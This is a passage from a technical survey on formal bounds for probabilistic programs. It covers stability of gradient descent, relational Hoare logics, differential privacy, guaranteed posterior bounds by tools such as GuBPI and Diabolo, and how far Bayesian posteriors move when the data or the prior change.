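4. On average, the distance therefore grows by at most $2L\alpha_t/n$ per step. The loop invariant is the current distance plus all the growth that the remaining steps can add. Both runs start from the same weights, so the average final distance is at most $(2L/n)\sum_t \alpha_t$.
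5. The loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, which gives

$$\epsilon = \frac{2L^2}{n} \sum_t \alpha_t.$$

With $L = 1$, 60,000 training examples (the size of the MNIST training set) and 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the bound is 0.00033 for a loss between 0 and 1. Replacing ten examples changes the average loss by at most ten times this bound, since we can replace them one at a time and add up the changes.

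Deep networks violate two of the assumptions. First, their loss isn't convex. Swapping two hidden neurons gives different weights but the same function, and so the same loss. The weights halfway between the two settings usually compute a different function with a higher loss, which is impossible if the loss is convex. Second, with ReLUs, the gradient jumps at the kinks, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

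Without convexity, the curvature can be as low as $-\beta$, so a step on the same example can multiply the distance by $1 + \alpha_t\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and the other numbers as before, this factor is 1.01 per step, and the bound rises from 0.00033 to 0.70.

Hardt and colleagues also give a bound for smooth non-convex losses when step sizes shrink during training. According to *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), the bound allows the number of steps to grow somewhat faster than the number of examples without harming generalisation. Because the loss must be smooth, the bound does not cover ReLU networks.

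### Bounding a training run with intervals

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does not require convexity and works for ReLU networks. It computes a set that contains every weight vector training could produce if someone altered the training data within stated limits, by removing, replacing or slightly changing up to a given number of examples.

The simplest version of the method keeps an interval for every weight. At each training step, it propagates the intervals forwards through the network and backwards through the gradient calculation, allows for the worst changes to the current batch, and updates the intervals. The final intervals form a box of weights. A verifier can then use the methods for Bayesian networks from the previous section to check a prediction for all weights in the box. If the prediction is the same throughout the box, none of the allowed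 changes to the data can alter it.

Abstract Gradient Training fixes the initial weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate. This makes the program deterministic, so the guarantee holds with certainty for that one training run. The uniform stability bound instead averages over the random choice of examples. It also holds for any two training sets that differ in one example, whereas Abstract Gradient Training starts from a particular data set and has to repeat the calculation for a new one.

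Intervals can become very wide over many steps. For a single weight $w$ with the loss $\frac12(w - z)^2$, each step computes $w - \alpha(w - z)$, which multiplies the distance between any two values of $w$ by $1 - \alpha$. But plain interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $w$ as independent, so it combines the lowest $w$ with the largest gradient and multiplies the interval's width by $1 + \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the true range shrinks to 0.004% of its width in 1,000 steps, while the computed interval grows about 21,000-fold. IBP has the same problem with recurrent networks. Sosnin and colleagues also describe tighter versions that use polytopes or mixed-integer constraints to track how weights depend on each other, but these require solving optimisation problems at every training step.

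### When two runs take different branches

The main weakness of the calculus is its branch rule, which gives an infinite bound whenever two runs take different branches. This happens even in the two-line network from the opening section, which applies a ReLU to $v = 2x + 1$. The inputs $-0.6$ and $-0.4$ lead to different branches, so the bound is infinite, although the outputs are 0 and 0.2. The problem disappears if the program computes `y := max(0, v)` in a single assignment, because the assignment rule then applies.

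Wang, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs with Randomized Variable-Dependent Termination Time*, argue that little is lost by excluding branches on program variables, since two branches that do completely different things usually destroy sensitivity anyway. That is true of a threshold test but not of a ReLU, whose two branches agree at the point where it switches. The calculus doesn't check for such agreement, unlike the continuity analysis of Chaudhuri and co-authors.

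Loops cause a similar difficulty when one run stops before the other. Suppose a program tosses a coin $N$ times, with probability $p$ of heads, and counts the heads in $k$. If the two runs have different values of $N$, the ordinary loop rule fails. Aguirre and colleagues therefore add rules that let one run continue while the other stands still, and average over the draws of the run that continues. With $m$ for the number of tosses left, a suitable invariant is

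$$I = |k_1 - k_2| + p\,|m_1 - m_2|.$$

While both runs are tossing, they use the same coin flips and $I$ stays the same. When only the first run is still tossing, each toss raises the first term by at most $p$ on average and lowers the second by $p$. At the start, $I$ equals $p\,|N_1 - N_2|$. If the coin is fair and the runs make 100 and 103 tosses, their counts therefore differ by at most 1.5 on average.

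The paper's invariant puts all the terms inside one absolute value and fails for some pairs of states. For example, if the first run is one head behind with two fair tosses left and the second run has finished, the invariant's value is 0 before the next toss and 0.5 after it. The paper's bound is still correct, as the invariant above shows.

The new loop rule applies only to loops that terminate with probability 1. The probability that a loop is still running must also fall faster than the distance between the runs can grow.

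The method of Wang, Fu and colleagues handles loops in which the number of rounds is random and depends on the input, such as

```
while x <= 1000 do
    x := x + sample(uniform between 0 and 1)
```

Two runs that start 0.01 apart and share their random draws stay 0.01 apart until one of them passes 1000. In any round, the probability that only one run stops is at most 0.01, because this requires the threshold to fall between them. The other run is then within 0.01 of the threshold, so it needs very few further rounds. The method bounds the number of rounds using a ranking supermartingale, a quantity that falls by at least a fixed amount per round on average until the loop ends. In this example, the remaining distance to the threshold works, with a small allowance for overshooting.

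Software can search for such quantities automatically by solving constraints, so this method needs less human help than the calculus. But its guarantee is weaker. Aguirre and colleagues point out that it shows only that some finite Lipschitz constant exists, while their calculus gives a value.

### Programs that draw different numbers of times

Couplings are easy to build when two runs make the same draws in the same order, and most earlier logics require this. These logics build on probabilistic relational Hoare logic (pRHL), a 2009 system of rules for proving that two programs' outputs satisfy a given relation. Barthe, Espitau and colleagues extended pRHL to distances and called the result EpRHL.

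Avanzini, Barthe and colleagues (2024) write in *A quantitative probabilistic relational Hoare logic* that pRHL cannot prove some simple facts. It cannot prove that drawing a pair of bits at once gives the same distribution as drawing them one after the other, or that redrawing until the result lies outside a forbidden set is the same as drawing uniformly from the allowed values. In both cases the two programs draw different numbers of times, so the proof can't match the draws one to one. Extensions of pRHL, including EpRHL, have the same limitation.

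Their own logic, eRHL, closes it. As in the calculus of Aguirre and colleagues, its assertions are numbers that depend on a pair of states. A claim has the form

$$\{\varphi\}\; c_1 \sim c_2\; \{\psi\},$$

which means that some coupling of the two output distributions has an average $\psi$ of at most $\varphi$. The programs may differ, and one may be more likely to terminate than the other. For programs that terminate with probability 1, Avanzini and colleagues prove that eRHL is sound and complete for three kinds of claim: that two programs are equivalent, that their outputs are within a given total variation distance, and that a program satisfies differential privacy.

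Completeness is a weaker property for a logic than for a verifier. It means every true claim of the given kind has a proof in the logic, but someone still has to find the proof.

The completeness results rely on a duality theorem from optimal transport, the theory of moving goods at the lowest cost. For a distance or other cost $Q$,

$$\inf_{\text{couplings}} \mathbb{E}\,[Q(y_1, y_2)] \;=\; \sup_{Q_1,\, Q_2} \big(\mathbb{E}\,[Q_1(y_1)] + \mathbb{E}\,[Q_2(y_2)]\big),$$

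where the right-hand side ranges over all bounded functions with $Q_1(y_1) + Q_2(y_2) \le Q(y_1, y_2)$ for every pair of outputs. Each average on the right involves only one program. The prover can therefore analyse the two programs separately, and it no longer matters whether their draws or branches match.

Barthe, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Relational Logic for Infinite-Dimensional Quantum Programs with Unbounded Assertions*, give an example. One program draws a bit $x$ that is 1 with probability ¼. The other tosses two fair coins $y$ and $y'$ and computes "$y$ and $y'$", which is also 1 with probability ¼. To prove that the results have the same distribution, set $Q = 0$ if $x$ equals "$y$ and $y'$", and $Q = \infty$ otherwise. Any allowed functions then satisfy $Q_1(x) + Q_2(y, y') \le 0$ whenever the results agree. The two averages add up to

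$$\tfrac14\big[Q_1(0) + Q_2(0,0)\big] + \tfrac14\big[Q_1(0) + Q_2(0,1)\big] + \tfrac14\big[Q_1(0) + Q_2(1,0)\big] + \tfrac14\big[Q_1(1) + Q_2(1,1)\big].$$

Every bracket is at most 0, so the sum is too. By duality, the best coupling has cost 0, and the two results have the same distribution.

The same method solves the coin-toss program for which the step-by-step calculation gave ½. In each run, each of the four combinations of $x$ and $y$ has probability ¼. For any allowed $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, the two averages again add up to at most 0. Working backwards step by step loses no precision here, because ordinary averages of a single run compose exactly.

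Avanzini and colleagues proved completeness only for certain claims. Barthe, Gao and colleagues showed in *Complete Quantum Relational Hoare Logics from Optimal Transport Duality* (2025) that eRHL is complete for every bounded $\psi$. This result excluded distances such as $|x_1 - x_2|$, which are unbounded when the outputs can be arbitrarily large. The 2026 paper removed this restriction for a closely related logic, where three rules are enough to prove every valid claim about programs that terminate with probability 1.

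A proof by duality has to work for every allowed pair $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, while a proof by coupling needs just one coupling. Couplings therefore remain more convenient when the random draws correspond. Foxtrot, a logic presented in *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025), can also make them correspond. It lets a proof draw random values ahead of time and store them on a "tape" from which the program later reads. It can thus couple a 3-bit draw and a 5-bit draw, made by two parallel threads, with a single 8-bit draw. Foxtrot is designed to show that one program can replace another, so it does not give Lipschitz constants.

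### Differential privacy as a sensitivity bound

Differential privacy is a sensitivity claim about programs that publish results from personal data. It requires the output distribution to change little when one person's record changes. A program $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(A) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(B) \in S] + \delta.$$

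If $\epsilon = 0$, this condition limits the total variation distance to at most $\delta$. If $\delta = 0$, it limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The distance between two distributions is then the largest absolute value of the logarithm of this ratio, and $\epsilon$ is the Lipschitz constant per changed record, so changing three records can multiply a probability by at most $e^{3\epsilon}$.

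The ratio matters because a small total variation distance can still allow rare but serious events. Suppose a program publishes the full record of one randomly chosen person out of 1,000. Replacing one person's record changes the output distribution by only 0.001 in total variation, yet the program exposes someone every time it runs. It publishes Alice's record with probability 0.001 if her record is in the data and 0 if it isn't, so the ratio is infinite, and no finite $\epsilon$ is enough without a $\delta$ of at least 0.001. For the same reason, the stability bound for gradient descent does not guarantee privacy, however small it is.

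Randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with sensitive questions, is a simple private program. Suppose each person answers truthfully with probability ¾ and lies otherwise. The probability of a "yes" is then ¾ if the true answer is yes and ¼ if it is no. The ratio is 3, so $\epsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1.

An earlier logic for differential privacy, apRHL, cannot prove this two-outcome example, but eRHL can. The program is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-private if the probability that the first run's output is in $S$, plus $e^\epsilon$ times the probability that the second run's output is not in $S$, never exceeds $e^\epsilon + \delta$. For randomised response and the answer "yes", this sum is at most $\frac34 + 3 \cdot \frac34 = 3$, which equals $e^\epsilon$. Each term concerns only one run, so no coupling is necessary.

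The usual way to make a numerical result private is to add noise in proportion to the calculation's Lipschitz constant. A count changes by at most 1 when one record changes, so Laplace noise of scale $1/\epsilon$ makes it private with $\delta = 0$. If the constant has to cover all possible data sets, the program often adds far more noise than the actual data require. Sosnin and colleagues use Abstract Gradient Training to prove that a model's prediction stays the same under changes to its actual training set, so the program can add less noise to that prediction.

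### What computers check and what people supply

Barthe, Espitau and colleagues built EpRHL into EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for probabilistic programs, and used it to check their main examples, including the stability proof for gradient descent, a model of an evolving population, and a random process for colouring graphs. Li, Aguirre and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to check all of Foxtrot, including the proof that its rules are sound. *Quantitative Relational Program Logic (eRHL)* describes an eRHL-style logic in VCVio, a library for the proof assistant Lean. The logic treats exact couplings, approximate couplings and total variation distance as special cases.

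In all these systems, the computer checks the proof, but a person usually has to devise it. For gradient descent, someone has to choose the distance between weight vectors, decide that both runs pick the same index, and find the loop invariant. The bit-flipping program shows that an obvious coupling can be useless. The person writing the proof must also supply the mathematical facts behind individual steps, such as the fact that a gradient step on a smooth convex loss does not increase the distance between two weight vectors.

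Tools that are more automatic handle fewer programs. PSense (Huang et al., 2018) calculates sensitivity bounds by computer algebra. Aguirre et al. note that it supports total variation distance, but not general Kantorovich distances or loops without a fixed limit on iterations.

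## Can intervals bound the posterior of a program that conditions on data?

When a program conditions on data, the probability of an event is the total weight of the runs in which the event happens divided by the total weight of all runs. Without conditioning, the denominator is always 1, so a verifier can stop once it has found safe runs with a total probability of 0.9, because the probability of a safe output is then at least 0.9.

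When a program conditions on data, the posterior probability of a safe output is the weight of the safe runs divided by the total weight of all runs, which is usually unknown. Even if the safe runs have a total weight of at least 0.3, this probability could be close to 0, because the other runs might weigh 100. A verifier therefore needs an upper bound on the weight of the other runs to prove a lower bound on the posterior, and a lower bound on that weight to prove an upper bound.

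### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin's bias $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the coin shows heads once. How likely is it that $p > \tfrac12$?

```
p := sample(uniform between 0 and 1)
observe heads from Bernoulli(p)
return p
```

The weight of a run is $p$, the probability of heads. The runs with $p > \tfrac12$ have total weight $\int_{1/2}^1 p\,dp = \tfrac38$ and all runs together have weight $\tfrac12$, so the posterior probability that $p > \tfrac12$ is $\tfrac38 / \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$.

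A verifier that cannot solve integrals can cut the range of $p$ into four equal pieces. Each piece has probability ¼, and the weight on it lies between the smallest and largest values of $p$ in that piece.

| Runs | Lower bound on weight | Upper bound on weight |
|---|---|---|
| $p > \tfrac12$ | ¼ (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.3125 | ¼ (0.75 + 1) = 0.4375 |
| $p \le \tfrac12$ | ¼ (0 + 0.25) = 0.0625 | ¼ (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.1875 |

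If $A$ is the weight of the first group and $B$ that of the second, the posterior probability is $A/(A+B)$, which rises with $A$ and falls with $B$. It therefore lies between

$$\frac{0.3125}{0.3125 + 0.1875} = 0.625 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.4375}{0.4375 + 0.0625} = 0.875.$$

With eight pieces, $A$ lies between $(4+5+6+7)/64 = 22/64$ and $(5+6+7+8)/64 = 26/64$, and $B$ between $6/64$ and $10/64$. The bounds tighten to $22/32 = 0.6875$ and $26/32 = 0.8125$. Doubling the number of pieces halves the gap between them.

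Pairing each bound on $A$ with the opposite bound on $B$ gives tighter bounds on the posterior than bounding the total $A + B$ separately and then dividing. With four pieces, the separate method gives a lower bound of $0.3125/0.625 = 0.5$ and an upper bound of $0.4375/0.375 \approx 1.17$, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

### Interval traces

Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, extend this calculation to programs with recursion and any number of draws. Their tool, GuBPI, generates every random value from a uniform number between 0 and 1. A trace is the list of these numbers in one run, and an interval trace gives an interval for each. Running the program on an interval trace $t$ with interval arithmetic gives one interval for the returned value and one for the weight. The volume of $t$,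 the product of the lengths of its intervals, is the probability that the draws fall inside it. For a set $U$ of return values, GuBPI's bounds on the weight are

$$\sum_{t:\ \text{value inside } U} \text{vol}(t)\cdot \min \text{weight}(t) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{t:\ \text{value may be in } U} \text{vol}(t)\cdot \max \text{weight}(t).$$

The first sum is a sound lower bound if no two interval traces overlap, even if they leave gaps. The second is a sound upper bound if the traces cover all possible draws except a set of probability zero, even if some traces overlap.

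Beutner and colleagues also prove that suitable interval traces bring the two bounds arbitrarily close together if the program meets three conditions. It must terminate with probability 1. Its basic operations must be continuous apart from jumps between boxes, and must satisfy a further mild condition. It may use each random value at most once in each branch condition, once in each weight and once in the returned value.

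The last condition rules out a test such as $s - s \le 0$. The test is always true, but if $s$ lies between $a$ and $b$, interval arithmetic puts $s - s$ between $a - b$ and $b - a$. This range includes positive numbers however narrow the interval is, so the verifier can never decide the branch. The condition is stricter than necessary, since it also rules out $s - s \le 0.1$, which the verifier can decide once the intervals are at most 0.1 wide.

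The bounds may need infinitely many interval traces to converge. If the weight in the coin program were $1/\sqrt{p}$, the total weight would be 2, but the piece that touches $p = 0$ would always have an infinite upper bound. Lower bounds need only finitely many traces.

### Bounding value and weight together

A recursive program can have infinitely many paths. In an example from Beutner and colleagues, a pedestrian is lost on a long road, at most 3 km from home, and repeatedly walks up to 1 km in a random direction until reaching home. A step counter then shows a total of 1.1 km, with a standard deviation of 0.1 km. The task is to infer where the pedestrian started.

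GuBPI follows the paths symbolically up to a depth limit, then replaces the rest of the recursion with a summary computed by its interval type system. An interval type bounds a value and the weight of the computation that produces it. For the remaining walk, the type gives an added distance between 0 and infinity and a weight multiplier of exactly 1.

This crude summary is often good enough. If the pedestrian has already walked 1.5 km when GuBPI stops following the path, the total distance will be at least 1.5 km, so the weight is at most 0.0013, compared with 3.99 for a walk of exactly 1.1 km. If the pedestrian has walked only 0.5 km, the final weight could be anything from 0 to 3.99, so GuBPI has to follow the path further.

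When conditions and weights depend linearly on the draws, GuBPI cuts along the linear expressions instead of cutting each draw separately. It then has to compute the volumes of regions with slanted sides, but it needs far fewer pieces.

### Catching wrong output from samplers

Two standard sampling methods give different results for the pedestrian example: importance sampling, which runs the program and weights each run, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses gradients to explore the likely values. GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute bounds, which showed that the output of Pyro's HMC was wrong. The importance samples stayed within the bounds. Pyro took about an hour to draw 10,000 samples. The likely cause of the error, according to *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024), is an undocumented assumption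 in Pyro that every run makes the same number of draws.

Samplers are usually tested with simulation-based calibration. This method draws parameters from the prior, generates data from them, runs the sampler on the data and checks whether the ranks of the true parameters among the samples are evenly spread. On the pedestrian program, the test was inconclusive after 32 hours, and Beutner and colleagues estimate that a conclusive one would take over 300 hours. For a mixture of two Gaussians, where samplers often find only one of the two peaks, GuBPI took 39 seconds and calibration took an hour. With a second dimension, GuBPI took 4 hours and calibration took 1.5 hours.

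GuBPI's results also contradicted those of an older verifier on several queries, and a simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI. But GuBPI's results can also be wrong, because the soundness theorems cover the method and not the code. In *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues ran GuBPI on a program that terminates with probability 1 and has no conditioning. The total weight of such a program is exactly 1, but GuBPI gave an upper bound of 0.6981.

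### What remains after unrolling a loop

Zaiser and colleagues study programs with whole-number variables in which conditioning either keeps or rejects a run. They start with Elchanan Mossel's puzzle of how many throws it takes on average for a die to show 6, given that every throw was even. The answer is 1.5, because long sequences are more likely to include an odd number and be rejected. Most people answer 3, which would be correct for a die with only the faces 2, 4 and 6.

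Following the loop for two throws gives these probabilities:

- 1/6 for a 6 on the first throw;
- 1/18 for a first 6 on the second throw, after a 2 or a 4;
- 2/3 for an odd number, which rejects the run;
- 1/9 for a run that is still going.

The finished runs give lower bounds. For upper bounds, Zaiser and colleagues use the leftover probability of 1/9, which they call the residual mass. No accepted run weighs more than 1, so the unfinished runs can add at most 1/9 to any event. The total weight therefore lies between 2/9 and 1/3, and its true value is 1/4.

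The posterior probability of exactly one throw is 2/3. Dividing by separate bounds on the total gives a range from 1/2 to 5/4, and pairing the bounds as in the coin example lowers the upper bound to 5/6. Each further throw divides the leftover probability by three, so after ten throws it is below 0.00002.

### Contraction invariants

The residual mass cannot give an upper bound on the average number of throws, because the unfinished runs might take any number of further throws. Zaiser and colleagues' second method bounds all the later rounds at once. It looks for a contraction invariant, which is an assignment $\nu$ of weights to program states that is at least as large as the starting distribution. One round must also turn the unfinished part of $\nu$ into at most $c\,\nu$, for some fixed $c < 1$. The loop's output is then at most the finished part of $\nu$ times $1 + c + c^2 + \dots = 1/(1-c)$.

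For the die, let $\nu$ give weight $\alpha^n$ to the state "still throwing after $n$ throws". A throw leads to another throw with probability 1/3, so the condition is

$$\tfrac13\,\alpha^n \le c\,\alpha^{n+1}, \quad\text{or}\quad c\,\alpha \ge \tfrac13.$$

Each throw has probability 1/6 of being a 6, which ends the loop, so the finished part of $\nu$ needs weight $\alpha^{n-1}/(6c)$ at $n$ throws. With $c = \tfrac12$ and $\alpha = \tfrac23$, the probability of finishing after exactly $n$ even throws is at most $(2/3)^n$, while the true probability is $\tfrac12(1/3)^n$. Choosing $c = \tfrac56$ and $\alpha = 0.4$ gives the bound $3 \cdot 0.4^n$, which is looser for one or two throws but tighter for three or more.

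With the first choice, dividing by 2/9, the lower bound on the total weight, gives an upper bound of 27 on the average number of throws. This bound is far above 1.5 but finite. The tool, Diabolo, tightens it by unrolling the loop before applying the invariant. With 40 unrollings, it takes about a tenth of a second to show that the average is within a millionth of 1.5.

Diabolo searches for invariants among eventually geometric distributions, which can assign any values to small numbers but must then shrink by a fixed factor per step. The free initial values are needed because adding 1 to a geometrically distributed variable makes its distribution no longer geometric. Finding an invariant requires solving a system of polynomial inequalities. Exact solvers handled only the simplest cases, so Diabolo uses a numerical optimiser and then checks the solution with exact fractions.

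Diabolo found such bounds for 37 of 43 benchmark programs, each within 3 seconds. Five programs have no bound of this kind, and Diabolo ran out of time on one other. A bound can exist only if the probability of a long run falls exponentially with the run's length, which rules out a random walk that is equally likely to step towards its goal or away from it. Bounds that do exist can be loose. For a three-dimensional random walk, Diabolo could only place an average between 9.4 and 685,000.

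### Fixed points and weights inside loops

Wang, Yang and colleagues avoid unrolling. Let $h$ be a guess for the average final weight of a run that is about to start another round. If the average of $h$ after one round is at most $h$, then $h$ is an upper bound, and if it is at least $h$, then $h$ is a lower bound. For the die, one round turns $h$ into $\tfrac16 + \tfrac13 h$. The guess 0.3 becomes 0.267 and the guess 0.2 becomes 0.233, so the total weight is between 0.2 and 0.3.

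In general, $h$ depends on the program's variables. Wang, Yang and colleagues use polynomials for $h$ and find the coefficients with a linear or semidefinite solver. Polynomials approximate well only on bounded ranges, so the method stops a run that leaves a chosen range and bounds its weight directly. In the pedestrian example, any walk longer than 5 km has a weight below $10^{-329}$.

This argument requires bounded weights. Consider a loop that stops with probability ½ in each round and otherwise multiplies the weight by 3. The average weight is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac32 + \tfrac12\cdot(\tfrac32)^2 + \dots$, which is infinite, so the program has no posterior. One round turns a candidate bound $h$ into $\tfrac12 + \tfrac32 h$, and $h = -1$ satisfies the condition for an upper bound, so the rule would give $-1$ as an upper bound on an infinite quantity.

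Such loops matter in practice, for example in models of how species evolve. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove a version of the optional stopping theorem for these loops. The theorem is a result about the average of a random process at the moment it stops. Their version requires the probability of a long run to fall faster than the weight can grow, and the program's variables to change by a limited amount per step. The loop above meets these conditions if its factor is 1.1 instead of 3, and its average weight is then 1.11. Computing each bound for a simplified species model took about 15 seconds.

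The table compares running times with GuBPI's on the same programs.

| Program | GuBPI | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Die puzzle | 156 s | 0.0008 s (residual mass) |
| Random walk with a drift towards its goal | 90 s | 0.002 s (residual mass) |
| Pedestrian | 88 min | 53 min (polynomials) |
| Pedestrian, standard deviation 5 km | 648 s | 42 s (polynomials) |

The residual mass method's gains come from a narrower task, since GuBPI also handles continuous draws and weights other than 0 and 1. The polynomial method's solvers compute with rounded numbers, and its upper bound on a probability was negative for some of the pedestrian's starting points. Unlike Diabolo, the method has no exact check that would catch this error.

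*Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) bounds the posterior probability of properties of a whole run, such as a variable returning to some range again and again, instead of only properties of the final result.

### How does this differ from interval bound propagation?

Running a program on a single interval trace is IBP with the weight as an extra output, but the verifier must use the result differently.

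One box may be enough for a robustness proof, even if the bounds are loose. To bound a posterior, however, the verifier must calculate an average, and replacing the weight on each piece by its minimum or maximum loses precision even when the interval arithmetic is exact. The arithmetic is exact in the coin example, yet two pieces give only the range from 0.5 to 1. The verifier must therefore split every draw that matters. With ten pieces per draw, 3 draws need 1,000 boxes and 20 draws need $10^{20}$. Bayesian neural networks have thousands of random weights, which is far too many for this method.

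IBP doesn't need to split its inputs, so having 150,000 pixels isn't an obstacle in itself. The network's depth and width limit IBP, because the error from treating neurons as independent can grow with both.

Many observations can loosen interval bounds on a posterior, just as many layers can loosen them for a neural network. If the coin is tossed 100 times and shows 50 heads, the weight is $p^{50}(1-p)^{50}$. This varies by only 2% for $p$ between 0.50 and 0.51, but interval arithmetic combines the largest $p$ with the largest $1-p$, and its upper bound is 7.4 times its lower bound. So more data require narrower pieces, even with a single draw.

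GuBPI follows each program path separately, so its work can double at every conditional branch, just as branch and bound can double its cases at every undecided ReLU. On one medical benchmark without loops, GuBPI could not list all the paths in reasonable time.

### Could an interval stand for the observed data?

The bounds so far hold for one fixed data set. To prove robustness, a verifier could replace an observed number with an interval of possible values and compute the smallest and largest weight over that interval too. The resulting bounds would hold for every data set in which that number lies within the interval.

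Suppose a sensor reports the coin toss as a number $y$ between 0 and 1, with probability density $2\,[\,y\,p + (1-y)(1-p)\,]$. A reading of 1 gives the same posterior as seeing heads. If the true reading could be anything from 0.9 to 1, the weights on the four pieces, leaving out the factor 2, are:

| Range of $p$ | Smallest weight | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
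| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.70 | 1 |

The posterior probability of $p > \tfrac12$ is therefore at least $1.2/(1.2 + 0.8) = 0.6$ and at most $1.75/(1.75 + 0.25) = 0.875$. This proves that the coin probably favours heads, whatever the reading was within its range. As the pieces get smaller, the bounds approach the exact range, 0.7 to 0.75.

The bounds are exact here because a reading of 0.9 is the worst case for every piece. In other programs, different pieces may have different worst-case readings, even though there is only one true reading. The bounds then stay too wide until the verifier also splits the range of readings.

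GuBPI's underlying language already allows intervals as constants and treats an ordinary number as an interval of width zero. The polynomial method could treat the reading as an input variable, since its bounds hold for a range of starting values, but Diabolo needs fixed inputs. The published experiments with all three methods use fixed data, so they do not show how well such robustness proofs would work.

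Intervals would be difficult to use with large data sets. If each of 100 readings can change the weight by 5%, the upper bound on a run's weight can be $1.05^{100}$, or about 131, times the lower bound, and the posterior bounds become almost useless. Splitting each reading's range in two to tighten these bounds would produce $2^{100}$ cases.

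## How far can a posterior move when the data or the prior changes?

Conditioning can make a program very sensitive to its data. Suppose an unknown value $h$ is equally likely to be $-1$ or $+1$, and a sensor reports it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$:

```
h := sample(-1 or 1, each with probability 0.5)
observe y from Normal(h, s^2)
return h
```

A run's weight is proportional to $e^{-(y-h)^2/2s^2}$. The weight of $+1$ is therefore $e^{2y/s^2}$ times the weight of $-1$, and

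$$\Pr[h = 1 \mid y] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2y/s^2}}.$$

At a reading of 0, this probability is 0.5 and its slope is $1/(2s^2)$. The slope is only 0.5 when $s = 1$, but it is 50 when $s = 0.1$. In the second case, changing the reading from 0 to 0.01 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88.

The weights hardly change in absolute terms. With $s = 0.1$ and a reading near 0, both are about $2 \cdot 10^{-22}$, and moving the reading to 0.01 changes each by less than $10^{-21}$. A rejection sampler that keeps a run with probability equal to its weight would therefore behave almost identically on the two readings in any single attempt. But the sampler repeats the attempt until it keeps a run, so only the ratio of the weights matters, and that ratio changes from 1 to 7.4.

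The slope is steep only near 0, a reading ten standard deviations away from both hypotheses. The slope is practically zero at readings near $-1$ or $+1$. If the model is right, the sensor will almost never report a value near 0, but a broken sensor or an attacker could produce one.

### When is the posterior Lipschitz?

Andrew Stuart proved in 2010 that the posterior is locally Lipschitz in the data if the noise and the prior are Gaussian. Jonas Latz showed in 2019 that the posterior still depends continuously on the data under much weaker conditions. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) reviews this work and adds bounds on how far the posterior moves when the likelihood or the prior changes.

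Let $\Phi(x)$ measure how badly a parameter value $x$ fits the data. It is the negative log-likelihood, shifted so that the best-fitting value has $\Phi = 0$. The weight of $x$ is then $e^{-\Phi(x)}$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the evidence $Z$ is the average weight under the prior. If a change to the data or the model turns $\Phi$ into $\tilde\Phi$, the posterior moves by at most

$$TV \le \frac{1}{Z}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{prior}}\big|\Phi - \tilde\Phi\big|.$$

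If the prior changes instead, the posterior moves by at most $2/Z$ times the total variation distance between the two priors.

These bounds require a bounded likelihood, and the first also requires finite averages. The program may branch on $x$ in any way, because only the dependence on the data has to be smooth. Uniform noise violates this smoothness condition. If the sensor's error is uniform between $-1.05$ and $1.05$, a reading of 0.04 is possible under both hypotheses and leaves the probability at 0.5. A reading of 0.06 rules out $-1$, so the probability jumps to 1.

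In the Gaussian example, both hypotheses fit a reading of 0 equally well, so $Z = 1$. The sensitivity comes from $\Phi$, and Sprungk's bound gives a slope of 100, twice the true value. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, prove an upper bound that uses the fact that adding a constant to $\Phi$ does not change the posterior. For very small changes, this bound and their lower bound both give the true slope of exactly 50. When the reading moves from 0 to 0.01, the upper bound is 0.88, the lower bound is 0.12, and the true distance between the posteriors is 0.38.

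The factor $1/Z$ matters when the data fit only a small part of the prior. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 9.1%. If two people in 1,000 had the disease instead, it would be 16.7%. Changing the prior by 0.001 moves the posterior by 0.076, or 76 times as much. The evidence $Z$ is 0.011 under the first prior, so the bound allows a factor of 182.

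Cvetković and Lie conclude from their lower bounds that sensitivity must in general increase as the evidence falls. In the disease example, the bound shows that the posterior moves by at least 0.037, or 37 times the change in the prior. But if a change to the prior leaves the evidence the same, the bound only multiplies the change by $e^{-\max\Phi}/Z$. This factor never exceeds 1, because no weight is smaller than $e^{-\max\Phi}$, so the bound cannot show that the posterior moves more than the prior. In 1986, Diaconis and Freedman calculated the exact worst case for very small changes. It is the size of the derivative of the posterior with respect to the prior, which is $1/Z$ if the prior gives no single value a positive probability.

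### Does more data make the posterior less stable?

Statisticians often expect the prior to matter less as data accumulate. According to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior then concentrates around the true value, under suitable conditions and for any prior that doesn't exclude that value. But Sprungk points out that a prior can be very close to the original in total variation and still exclude a small neighbourhood of the true value.

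Suppose a coin has a uniform prior on its bias, and half of the tosses show heads. A second prior is also uniform but excludes biases between 0.499 and 0.501, so it is only 0.002 away from the first. The table compares this change with a switch to a smooth prior with density $2p$, which is 0.25 away from the uniform prior.

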